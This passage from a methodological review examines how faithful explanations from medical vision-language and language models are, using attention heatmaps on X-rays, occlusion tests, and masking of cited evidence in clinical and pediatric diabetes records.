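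The first test used 637 images on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the abnormal areas. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured how much of each box the highlights covered, then repeated the measurement with boxes in the wrong places. For the basic MedGemma, coverage was 3.7% for the correct boxes and between 4.2% and 5.2% for the misplaced ones.

The second test used exact outlines of the abnormalities in 643 images. No method put more than 22% of a vision-language model's heatmap inside the outlines.

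For the third test, they covered one patch at a time with grey and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer shifted. On a 16-by-16 grid, this takes 256 runs per X-ray. They then correlated the shifts with the attention weights.

| Model | Correlation between attention and shift | Attention inside the box | Measured effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, basic | −0.10 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
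| MedGemma, some layers fine-tuned | −0.05 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.17 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.12 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.14 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but it hardly uses the image. It gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time.

The negative correlations are too weak to show that attention reliably points away from the patches that matter, and on a second dataset MedGemma's were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. Like Kendall's tau on clinical notes, they also mostly reflect how unimportant items rank against one another. Integrated gradients had negative correlations too, so the problem isn't specific to attention. It is safer to conclude that readers can learn very little from these models' attention about which patches affected the answer.

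According to the audit, every vision-language model failed at least one test and both classifiers passed all three. The paper documents the failures better than the passes. It gives no patch-by-patch correlation for the classifiers, and it is doubtful that they did better on the outlines, because the one classifier with full figures put 20.9% of its heatmap inside the outlines, against 21.4% for the best version of MedGemma. Another test revealed the image bit by bit, starting with the most highlighted parts. A classifier scored 0.690 in that order and 0.666 in a random order, a statistically clear but small difference.

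CheXagent, a model specialized for X-rays, doesn't expose the attention weights needed for a heatmap. Sadanandan and Behzadan instead covered the area a radiologist had boxed and compared the effect on the model's output with that of covering a random area of the same size. Covering the boxed area had a clearly larger effect in one dataset but not in the other. This test needs only the model's outputs, so it also works when no heatmap is available.

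All this evidence concerns images, and models may use attention differently over words, but much of the procedure also applies to clinical notes. A researcher should first check whether the model uses the note at all. In *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a larger MedGemma gave the same answer to 85.0% of 2,499 questions when a blank grey image replaced the X-ray. Using another patient's X-ray changed only 19.6% of its answers. For text, the researcher could substitute an empty note or another patient's note.

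In clinical notes, evidence spans can replace the radiologists' outlines used for X-rays, and phrases of the same length elsewhere in the note can replace the misplaced boxes. The researcher can mask one sentence at a time instead of using grey patches, so a 100-sentence note would need only 100 model runs. Repeated facts are a bigger problem in notes than in X-rays, so the researcher should also mask all mentions of a diagnosis together.

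### Masking the evidence that a model cites

A language model can also generate a written explanation of its prediction, but that explanation needs testing as much as a heatmap does. In the anaesthetic-risk study, two anaesthesiologists assessed 40 of the model's rationales, and in 91% of their ratings they judged the rationale consistent with the classification's principles. However, Chen and colleagues used a different prompt for the rationales than for the predictions, so the rationales don't describe the runs that produced the reported accuracy.

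*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) redacted reasoning steps that commercial models gave for their answers to medical questions, and concluded that many of the steps did not affect the answers. It warns that the redaction marker may have distorted the results. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) used 150 medical exam questions and found that correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than wrong ones. One possible reason is that a model that has learned an answer well doesn't need any single clue.

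It is easier to check that a quotation appears in the record than to check that it affected the prediction. In *EVIGEN*, Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) first train a predictor that picks out passages from a patient's record and ranks them by integrated gradients. A language model then writes a rationale that quotes the top passages, and software confirms that each quotation is in the record. For death within a year, the predictor's AUC was 0.868 when it was given only the five top-ranked passages, close to its normal 0.871. With five passages chosen by similarity to a list of known risk factors, it was 0.661. The top passages are therefore nearly sufficient for the prediction, but the paper doesn't test what happens when they are removed from the record.

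Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records*. Their system, Cedar, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the first 18 months of records to predict how children with diabetes will be doing at 24 months. It lists the values behind each prediction, such as a blood glucose measure at a particular visit. Of 70,246 cited values, only 4 did not match the record.

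The researchers then masked cited values in 110 records and reran the model's reasoning step. Masking the top value changed the predicted probability by 0.11 on average, and masking the top ten changed it by 0.32, compared with 0.065 for ten random values. This is good evidence that the cited values, as a group, affect the prediction.

Palacios and colleagues also report sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but they define both differently from ERASER. Their sufficiency is

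1 − | p(whole record) − p(cited values only) |

so higher is better, and their score of 0.95 means that the prediction moved by 0.05 on average. Cedar cited between 26 and 29 values per record, which makes a high score easier to reach, and there was no comparison with the same number of random values. Their comprehensiveness is the share of cited values that change the prediction by at least 0.10 when masked alone. It was 0.08 for type 2 diabetes and 0.05 for type 1, so most of the values on the list had little effect on their own.

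Random values are also a weak control. The past measurements and diagnosis codes that define an outcome predicted it almost as well as Cedar did (mean AUC 0.79 against 0.81). A fixed list of each patient's latest relevant results, made without the model's citations, might therefore also have passed the masking test.

The cited items came from structured records, where missing values are common, so masking one leaves a fairly ordinary record. Removing a quoted sentence disrupts a note more, so a researcher should compare the effect with that of masking other passages of similar length and topic. This test would work even with commercial models whose attention weights are private.

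A model's errors can be hard to spot even if it passes a masking test. Two of the study's authors, both pediatric endocrinologists, read Cedar's evidence and reasoning for 63 cases without seeing its prediction, and said which prediction the evidence supported. Cedar had been wrong in 31 of the cases. At least one endocrinologist reached the same wrong answer in 29 of those, and both did in 24. They saw only the parts of the record that Cedar had cited, so they might have caught more of the errors with the full record.
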